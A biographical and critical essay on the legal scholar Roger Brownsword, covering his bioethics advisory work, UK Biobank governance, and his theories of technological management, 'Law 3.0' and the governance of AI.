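Brownsword was legal adviser to the House of Lords committee on stem cell research, which reported in 2002. The committee supported research on embryos up to fourteen days old, but wanted scientists to use embryos left over from fertility treatment unless there was an exceptional need to create new ones. Hansard's *HL Deb 05 December 2002 vol 641 cc1311-53* (2002) records that its chairman, Richard Harries, then Bishop of Oxford, thanked Brownsword and the scientific adviser, Chris Higgins, when the Lords debated the report. The committee's conclusions are compatible with Brownsword's own views, but it would be wrong to credit him with them, because specialist advisers help a committee understand evidence and the members decide what to recommend.

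He also advised a parliamentary committee on hybrid embryos, though Peruzzo and colleagues do not name it. Two committees considered the subject in 2007, one from the House of Commons and one from both Houses. Scientists in London and Newcastle wanted to put human genetic material into animal eggs because human eggs were scarce, but the government had proposed to ban most such work. In its *Fifth Report*, the Commons Select Committee on Science and Technology recorded that scientists disagreed over whether to call the embryos "pseudo-hybrids", "interspecies embryos" or "cybrids", and that the government's chief scientific adviser rejected both "hybrid" and "chimera". Parliament allowed the research under licence in 2008.

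From 2004 to 2010 Brownsword was a member of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent body that studies ethical problems in medicine and biology. He joined the working party, chaired by the zoologist John Krebs, that produced the council's report *Public health* (2007), and was one of three people who presented the report to journalists at the Science Media Centre.

The Nuffield Council on Bioethics working party recommended a "stewardship model" of government. Under this model, a state should help people to lead healthy lives, protect vulnerable groups and reduce unfair differences in health. It should also avoid coercing adults where it can, and minimise measures that people have not consented to or find unduly intrusive. To compare policies, the working party used an "intervention ladder", on which higher steps need stronger justification. At the lowest step, a government only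 monitors the situation. Higher up, it might provide information, make the healthy option the default, tax the unhealthy one or, at the top, remove the choice altogether.

Some critics asked what stewardship added to John Stuart Mill's principle that a state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Others thought the working party had confused several meanings of paternalism. Baldwin, Brownsword and Schmidt responded in *Stewardship, Paternalism and public health*. Brownsword then developed his own answer in *Public Health Interventions* (2013), arguing that liberal principles such as Mill's take for granted that the basic conditions for human well-being already exist. Stewardship is the job of protecting those conditions, which he compared to the staging on which all human activity takes place.

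This explains well why a government may act against an epidemic or contaminated water. It is less helpful for justifying the kind of measure that made New York City's public health programme controversial, such as the attempt to limit the size of sugary drinks. A large drink does not threaten the basic conditions of anyone else's life, so a liberal would still ask why the government should stop an adult from buying one.

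Brownsword clearly helped to develop and defend the stewardship model, though there is no evidence that he invented it, and the idea of protecting basic conditions became central to his later work. A decade later, in *public health ten years*, the Nuffield Council on Bioethics acknowledged that health had become a more global issue since its 2007 report but considered that the report's principles had not aged.

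### UK Biobank

UK Biobank stores biological samples and health data from about 500,000 people, aged 40 to 69 when they joined. They agreed to health research in general, since nobody could tell them which studies scientists would propose decades later. An ordinary research ethics committee approves a project once and does not usually follow its progress, so Biobank's main funders, the Medical Research Council and the Wellcome Trust, set up a separate Ethics and Governance Council in 2004.

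Laurie, Hunt and Richards (2009), who then ran the council, explained in *UK Biobank Ethics and Governance Council* that it advised UK Biobank and monitored whether the project kept the promises in its published ethics framework. The council normally raised concerns informally. It could then send a formal statement of concern to the board or the funders and, if necessary, say publicly what UK Biobank should or should not do, but it could not stop UK Biobank from acting. A 2003 government white paper had envisaged a council with a veto over uses of the data and samples, but the funders chose an advisory body, paid for it and approved its members.

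In 2007, for example, UK Biobank found that its back-up system made it impossible to keep its promise to destroy the data of any participant who withdrew completely. The council questioned the staff responsible and concluded that the essential promise was that researchers would not use the data again, which UK Biobank could still keep. The council had the leaflets corrected and the change announced online. This was sensible, although people who had joined earlier had agreed to something slightly different.

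Brownsword chaired the UK Biobank Ethics and Governance Council from 2011 to 2015. The council's *Past, present, future* (2015) includes his account of the job, given at a conference in November 2014. He described the council as a "critical friend" that should help UK Biobank to understand ethical issues, without imposing its own view, so that the organisation came to "internalise" its responsibilities. The council's main priority was to protect participants, but because its resources were limited, it had to concentrate on new and important questions. The main ones in his time were how to oversee researchers' access to the data and what to tell participants about their health.

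The second question became urgent when UK Biobank began a project to scan the brains, hearts and bodies of 100,000 participants. Scans sometimes reveal an "incidental finding", such as a possible tumour that nobody was looking for. UK Biobank decided that if the radiographer operating the scanner happened to notice something worrying, a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in reading scans, should check it. If the radiologist agreed it might be serious, UK Biobank would write to the participant and their family doctor. The alternative was for radiologists to examine every scan.

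Gibson, Littlejohns and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of detecting potentially serious incidental findings during multi-modal imaging*, tested both methods on the first 1,000 people scanned. Brownsword was one of the fourteen authors and the only one based in a law school. Radiographers flagged 66 people, and radiologists confirmed a potentially serious finding in 18 of them. Radiologists who did not know what the radiographers had flagged also examined everyone's scans and identified potentially serious findings in 179 people, including the same 18. The researchers followed these 179 people for about six months to see what the findings turned out to be.

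| Per 1,000 people scanned | Radiographer flagging | Radiologist reads every scan |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially serious finding | 18 | 179 |
| Proved serious | 5 | 21 |
| Did not prove serious | 13 | 158 |

Reading every scan found 16 more people with a serious condition, including three with lung tumours, but it also produced 145 more false alarms. Some of the false alarms did harm. Twelve people whose findings did not prove serious had an invasive procedure or an operation, as did eleven people with a serious condition. Family doctors thought the news had done more harm than good to 35 of the 86 patients they assessed. The participants were more positive, and 142 of the 145 who answered were glad to have been told.

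Gibson and colleagues concluded that radiographer flagging was the more justified method for UK Biobank. They reasoned that a missed disease leaves a participant no worse off than before the scan, while a false alarm can harm a healthy person and wastes the health service's money. Several of them worked for UK Biobank and were assessing its policy, but the numbers support their concern about false alarms.

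The moral argument is more open to question because it relies on the view that failing to help someone is less serious than harming them. Beyleveld and Brownsword's theory includes a duty to help others when doing so would not impose a comparable burden, and a participant with an undetected lung tumour might well appeal to it. Whether 145 false alarms are a comparable burden is hard to say. The argument also depends on participants knowing that the scan is not a health check, but about a quarter of those who answered a questionnaire wrongly believed that they could choose whether to hear about a serious finding. UK Biobank later made its information clearer. It has kept radiographer flagging, according to *The UK Biobank imaging enhancement of 100,000 participants*. The council has since become the Ethics Advisory Committee.

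### Screening and prenatal tests

False alarms are also a central problem in screening, where a health service tests large numbers of apparently healthy people. From 2010 to 2022, Brownsword was a member of the UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers and the National Health Service on which tests to offer. The committee makes its recommendations collectively, and none is known to be specifically his. According to King's College London, he also joined Academy of Medical Sciences and Royal Society groups on the future of drugs, on neuroscience and the law, and on machine learning.

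His academic work shows more of his views on screening. In 2016 the committee recommended adding non-invasive prenatal testing to the existing screening for Down's syndrome and two rarer conditions. The test analyses fragments of placental DNA in a pregnant woman's blood. It carries no risk of miscarriage, unlike the invasive tests used to confirm a diagnosis, and it produces fewer false alarms than older screening tests.

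In "Testing Times Ahead" (2018), Brownsword and Jeffrey Wale, a law lecturer at Bournemouth University, discussed non-invasive prenatal testing. They argued that regulators should ask what sort of community they are helping to create, as well as whether each woman has given proper consent. A safe and simple test is likely to become routine, and many separate decisions could together change how a community regards people with disabilities.

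This argument gives more weight to shared values than one might expect from a defender of dignity as empowerment, and a dignitarian could agree with much of it. But Brownsword can ask what a community values without committing himself to overriding a woman's choice, and a community that values reproductive freedom highly could decide to offer the test to everyone.

He returned to bioethics when he co-edited the *Research Handbook on Law, Governance and Bioethics* (2025) with Beyleveld and the philosopher Marcus Düwell. Beyleveld, Brownsword and Düwell (2025) argued in *Introduction to law, governance and bioethics* that bioethics cannot continue with the methods of recent decades, because AI is changing how people communicate and acquire knowledge while climate change and the loss of species threaten the natural world. They thought that law has to adapt too, and that legal solutions would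 succeed only as part of wider government action.

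## From biotechnology to technological management and AI

In the 1990s Brownsword mostly asked how the law should regulate genetics. He then became interested in how regulators use technology to control people. A railway company that wants passengers to buy tickets can make a rule and employ inspectors, or it can install barriers that open only for a valid ticket. Brownsword called controls like the barrier "techno-regulation". In Bournemouth University's list of his publications, the term first appears in the title of a 2004 chapter, "What the World Needs Now: Techno-Regulation, Human Rights and Human Dignity". He was still working on rights and dignity, but was now concerned that regulators' own tools threatened them.

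### East Coast and West Coast

Lawrence Lessig, writing about the internet, had contrasted "East Coast code", the statutes that Congress passes in Washington, with "West Coast code", the software that programmers write in California. In "Code, Control, and Choice: Why East is East and West is West" (2005), Brownsword turned the contrast into a choice between two ways of governing a whole society.

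He described the choice to Peruzzo and colleagues in 2024. On the West Coast, technology manages every risk and nobody will hurt you. On the East Coast you deal with other people, which is messy and risky but "all too human". He had ended the article by admitting that he did not know which he would choose. Few of the people he asked found the choice difficult, but they split about evenly between the two coasts. His interviewers reminded him that a year after the article he had suggested a "Middle West", and he agreed that the middle was best.

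A few conversations are not much evidence of what the public wants, but they seem to have influenced him. He reasoned that if people hold firm and opposite preferences, perhaps those who agree should form communities and choose together. The thought experiment also makes the West Coast look better than it would be in practice, because it assumes that the technology works and that whoever controls it can be trusted.

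In *Rights, Regulation, and the Technological Revolution* (2008), Brownsword discussed technology as both a problem and an opportunity for regulators. The problems were much the same as those he and Yeung had listed in 2007. He predicted that regulators struggling with these problems would rely more on technical controls, at first to support legal rules and eventually to replace some of them. He worried that these controls would make regulation more effective but less legitimate, and that they could corrode a moral community, because people who are prevented from doing wrong have little reason to ask what is right.

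### Technological management

By 2011 he was using the term "technological management", which he defined most fully in *Law, Technology and Society* (2019). William Lucy's *Law School 2061*, which reviews that book and *Law 3.0* (2020), quotes the definition. Technological management means designing products or places, or automating processes, to control a risk. It works either by making an action impossible or by removing the people who might break a rule or suffer when someone else does. For example, a car can be built so that it cannot exceed the speed limit, and a fully automated warehouse has no workers to ignore safety rules or be injured.

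Brownsword distinguished three "registers" in which a regulator can address people. A sign asking drivers to slow down for the sake of local children appeals to their morals, and a speed camera appeals to their interest in avoiding a fine. A speed limiter determines what drivers can do, without appealing to either. The camera does not count as technological management, because drivers can still speed.

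All of these belong to what he called the regulatory environment, which is everything that steers conduct in a given setting. In *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented* (2019), he suggested mapping it by asking whether each measure is a rule or a technology, and whether it comes from a public or a private body. If it is a technology, he also asked whether it merely encourages people or leaves them no option, and whether it operates outside the person or inside, as an implant would. Private bodies matter because companies design most of the products and platforms that people use, so a lawyer who looks only at legislation will miss much of what controls people's conduct.

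### The drone at Gatwick

Brownsword uses the closure of Gatwick, one of London's main airports, as an example of how lawyers now think. Shortly before Christmas 2018, the airport closed for two days after people reported a drone near the airfield. He uses the responses to illustrate what he calls Law 1.0, Law 2.0 and Law 3.0. He adapted the numbering from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, according to Yeliz Figen Döker's *Roger Brownsword (2024) The Future of Governance* (2025), a review of one of his later books.

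In Law 1.0, a lawyer applies existing rules and general principles to the new problem. The law already banned drones from a zone around airfields. The lawyer would therefore ask whether the operator had broken the ban, and perhaps whether the airlines could sue for their losses, but the answers are little help if nobody can find the operator.

In Law 2.0, the question is whether the rules serve their purpose. The British Airline Pilots' Association thought the zone was too small and the police did too little to enforce it. The government responded by announcing new police powers and extending the zone to three miles around airports.

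In Law 3.0, regulators consider technical solutions alongside the rules. They might require "geofencing", software that stops a drone from flying into a protected area, or buy equipment that can bring a drone down. By May 2019 Britain's air traffic control company was claiming that most modern, high-end drones already had geofencing.

The example also shows why Law 3.0 still needs rules, because someone determined to cause trouble could use a drone without the software. As Lucy pointed out, there was no footage of the Gatwick drone, and some people doubted that it existed. If they were right, geofencing would not have kept the airport open.

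Brownsword traced Law 2.0 back to industrialisation. Criminal law traditionally punished people who meant to do wrong, but from the mid-nineteenth century English and American courts convicted sellers of adulterated food without proof of intent or negligence. Contract law changed too. In *Parker v South Eastern Railway* (1877), the court asked whether the railway had given reasonable notice of its terms rather than whether the customer had agreed to them. In vitro fertilisation later exposed a gap in the law, which Parliament filled with the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990.

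Regulators have applied all three ways of thinking to online privacy. They first relied on consent, a traditional legal idea. When it became clear that people click "agree" without reading, a general standard of reasonable business practice looked more promising. Regulators can now also ask companies to build privacy protection into their products.

The American judge Frank Easterbrook argued in 1996 that lawyers didn't need a "law of cyberspace" any more than they needed a "law of the horse", because general principles were enough. According to Döker, Brownsword thinks Easterbrook underestimated technological change and overestimated how far old principles could adapt. Brownsword has also acknowledged that most of Easterbrook's article instead argues for clear rules and property rights that help people to bargain.

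### Three responsibilities

Law 3.0 gives regulators more options without telling them which to choose. In *Law, Technology and Society*, Brownsword gave them three responsibilities, in order of importance:

1. Protect the commons, the conditions on which human life, self-development and agency all depend.
2. Maintain the kind of community that its citizens distinctively value.
3. Balance the competing legitimate interests of people within that community.

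He explained the order to Peruzzo and colleagues by imagining people who arrive on an empty Earth with today's knowledge. They have different values and plan to form different communities, but they would all agree not to damage the planet or their chance of living together peacefully. He borrowed John Rawls's term "lexical priority" for the ranking, meaning that protecting the commons always outweighs the other two responsibilities. He therefore defended the precautionary principle, under which governments should act against serious environmental threats before the evidence is certain. In his view, the objection that precaution is expensive belongs to a lower level of the ranking.

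Protecting the commons also limits technological management, because the commons include the conditions for agency. Lucy explained this by comparing agency to playing the piano, which people learn by practising. Someone who rarely has to decide how to behave gets little practice, so a regulator who values agency cannot make technological management the default. Here the concern for agency in *Law as a Moral Judgment* limits what regulators may build as well as what rules they may make.

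The ranking does not help when two parts of the commons conflict. Suppose software could stop laboratories from making dangerous viruses. It would protect human life but leave scientists with one less moral decision, and both life and agency come under the first responsibility. Most people would accept the software because a single control does so little harm to agency, but thousands of controls could together do serious harm, and the ranking gives no way to tell when there are too many. Absolute priority is also hard to accept for very small risks. Almost any activity has some effect on the environment, so Brownsword needs a threshold below which an effect does not count as a threat to the commons.

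### Lucy's objections

Lucy, who teaches law at Durham University, greatly admired the two books and called Brownsword the leading legal scholar of technological management. He presented his objections as the findings of legal historians in 2061, a year he took from the title of one of Brownsword's articles.

The historians find one clean break rather than Brownsword's three stages. It separates Law 1.0 from a "regulatory paradigm", fully developed by the late 1970s, in which anything can count as a problem, anything that works can count as a solution, and the regulator resembles a heating engineer called out to fix a fault. Lucy also doubted that Law 2.0 was new. In 1751 Parliament set up four committees to review the mass of statutes on trade, highways, felonies and the poor, because lawmakers pursuing one goal after another had left the law incoherent.

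Brownsword has a good answer to much of this. Law 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0 are ways of thinking, and people can use all three at once, as they did after Gatwick. The committees of 1751 are a problem for his claim that industrialisation produced Law 2.0, but they are equally a problem for Lucy's own date in the 1970s. There is also a strong reason to distinguish Law 2.0 from Law 3.0, because a driver can disobey a speed limit that serves a policy, whereas a speed limiter prevents the driver from speeding. Lucy recognised this difference, which is the one that matters for agency, when he explained the books.

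His other objection, that Brownsword undervalued general rules, is harder to answer. When the same rules apply to everyone, people have equal legal status, unlike in feudal societies, where a lord and a serf had different rights. Lucy imagined a future in which governments use AI to send each citizen personal legal instructions, which protesters call "Feudalism 2.0". He also thought judges could adapt old principles to new problems. In *Law, Technology and Society*, Brownsword favoured leaving liability for driverless cars to regulators after public debate. In Lucy's imagined future, the courts tire of waiting for legislation and adopt a rule that other courts had developed from cases about animals.

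Brownsword wanted to keep the older legal ideals. He argued that the rule of law and liberty should apply to technical controls as well as to rules, and that regulators should check that all their measures, public and private, cohere with their responsibilities. These requirements would rule out some of the abuses Lucy imagined, but they do not explain why living under the same rules as everyone else is valuable. Brownsword could treat equal legal status as something a community may choose to value, though Lucy would probably think that makes it too optional.

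### Artificial intelligence

Brownsword was writing about responsibility for automated systems by 2011, and he later joined the Royal Society's working party on machine learning, which reported in 2017. That year he also published "From Erewhon to AlphaGo", an article on whether people should destroy the machines to protect human dignity. *Erewhon* is Samuel Butler's 1872 novel about a country that destroyed its machines for fear that they would dominate people. AlphaGo is the program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016.

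By 2024 he expected AI to make some complaints about law worse and to ease others. He told Peruzzo and colleagues to imagine an algorithm that refuses someone bail without explanation. The algorithm might look neutral, but it could reproduce the old pattern in which richer defendants get bail and poorer ones don't. On the other hand, eBay automatically settles millions of small disputes a year, many of them between people who could never afford to go to court.

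Brownsword was sceptical of the European Union's aim of "human-centric" AI, which an expert group had recommended before the EU drafted its AI Act. He wondered how AI could be human-centric when its purpose is largely to take humans out of the process. His objection is a little hasty, because a machine can take people out of a process and still serve them very well, as a washing machine does. But it does hold against anyone who uses "human-centric" to promise that a person will make the decision.

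He had a similar concern about "trust". To trust a person, he said, is to judge their character and rely on their word without wanting a guarantee. He compared this with international trade, where a buyer and seller who do not know each other use a bank's letter of credit, but may stop needing it after years of dealing together. When his friends say they would not trust a driverless car, they mean that it might crash. Companies and governments that promote trust in AI likewise usually mean that it is safe and reliable. He feared that the word's moral sense was being diluted, though he did not think anyone was conspiring to change its meaning, and he saw the same happening to "responsibility" and "justice". His warning is useful because a perfectly reliable machine can still serve its owner at the user's expense.

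His chapter "Treating AI as a Legal Person: Simply a Means to a Regulatory End?" came out in March 2025 in Hart Publishing's *The Future of the Person*. The law already treats companies as persons, so that they can own property and be sued, without supposing that they have feelings. Giving an AI system the same status could be a practical way to deal with the harm it causes, but it could also let the developer avoid liability if the system had no money to pay compensation. On the theory Brownsword developed with Beyleveld, whether an AI system deserves rights for its own sake would depend on whether it was an agent, not on practical convenience.

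### Who should choose

Brownsword told his interviewers that the main issue of the coming decades would be how far to govern through humans and how far through machines, and that people would be discontented either way. He thought each community should decide for itself, and that it might accept machines for some purposes and insist on humans for others.

Some decisions have to cover a large area, such as those about railway tracks, which must join up, but others can be local. He recalled that different areas of Wales once voted separately on whether pubs could open on Sundays. He took the same view of human enhancement. If a treatment allowed people to live to 150, one community could permit it and another could ban it, and people who disagreed with a ban could travel if they could afford to.

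One of the interviewers, Murilo Vilaça, objected that in Brazil national law can protect women's reproductive freedom in regions where men hold most of the power. Brownsword conceded that although local choice sounds democratic, where patriarchy prevails it may simply give control to a group with regressive views that a national government could have counteracted.

The concession matters because his proposal relies on communities without settling who speaks for them. He could reply that patriarchal control denies women the conditions for agency and therefore damages the commons, so no community may choose it. That reply would be consistent with his ranking, but it would also let outsiders challenge many local decisions, since much of what communities do affects somebody's agency.

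Communities may also have less choice than he would like. He acknowledged that technology companies "basically call the shots" and can threaten to move to a country with more convenient laws. He had earlier proposed an international observatory to follow new technologies, but by 2024 he saw little prospect of one while countries such as the United States and China were uninterested.

### From law to governance

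In his recent books, Brownsword treats law as one form of governance among several. He explained this change in *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology* (2025), based on a lecture he gave in Leiden in June 2024. Lawyers first applied familiar legal ideas to each new technology, then studied how to regulate technologies and how to use them to regulate. He now wanted lawyers to compare "governance projects", including law, ethics, markets, religion and software. One advantage is that nobody has to decide whether computer code is really law. He still uses Lon Fuller's description of law as the enterprise of governing conduct by rules, as he and Beyleveld did in 1986, but now stresses "governing".

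In his view, law had faults long before modern technology. The people who run it can be self-interested, lawyers can exploit vague wording, anyone can choose to break a rule, and the law usually responds only after the damage is done. These faults make technological alternatives attractive. In *Technology As Regulation*, he expected people to resist tools that violated dignity or privacy, or whose promoters they did not trust. He added in *Law's Imperfect Governance* (2025) that a community considering a move to governance by technology should first ask whether the tools would preserve the conditions that human life and agency depend on.

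*The Future of Governance* (2024) introduces these ideas to law students. Döker thought it gave a concise overview and made good use of Brownsword's experience as a student and teacher, but covered many key concepts without examining them in depth. That criticism is fair, though less serious for an introduction than for his other books. She also described his reply to the charge that Law 3.0, which he presents as thinking outside the box, is just another box. He accepts that any way of thinking needs a framework, but objects that the Law 1.0 framework no longer works well enough.

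*Law, Technology and Governance*, which followed in 2025, is more systematic. Brownsword examines the problems of governing by law, regulation, ethics and technology, and judges all four by the same idea of good governance. This makes the comparison fairer, since someone who lists only the faults of law will easily conclude that machines would do better. It also makes the comparison depend heavily on his idea of good governance. In 1986 he and Beyleveld had argued that a seriously immoral rule was not law at all. He can now criticise such a rule, or a piece of software, without first establishing that claim, but he still has to show why everyone should accept his standard.

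He takes up that task in the last part of *The Evolution of Law, Regulation and Technology* (2026), where he sets out a new jurisprudence of governance. This part has chapters on hybrids of rules and technology and on the limits of governance. Another chapter, "What the World Needs Now: Good Governance", repeats the opening words of the title of his 2004 work on techno-regulation.
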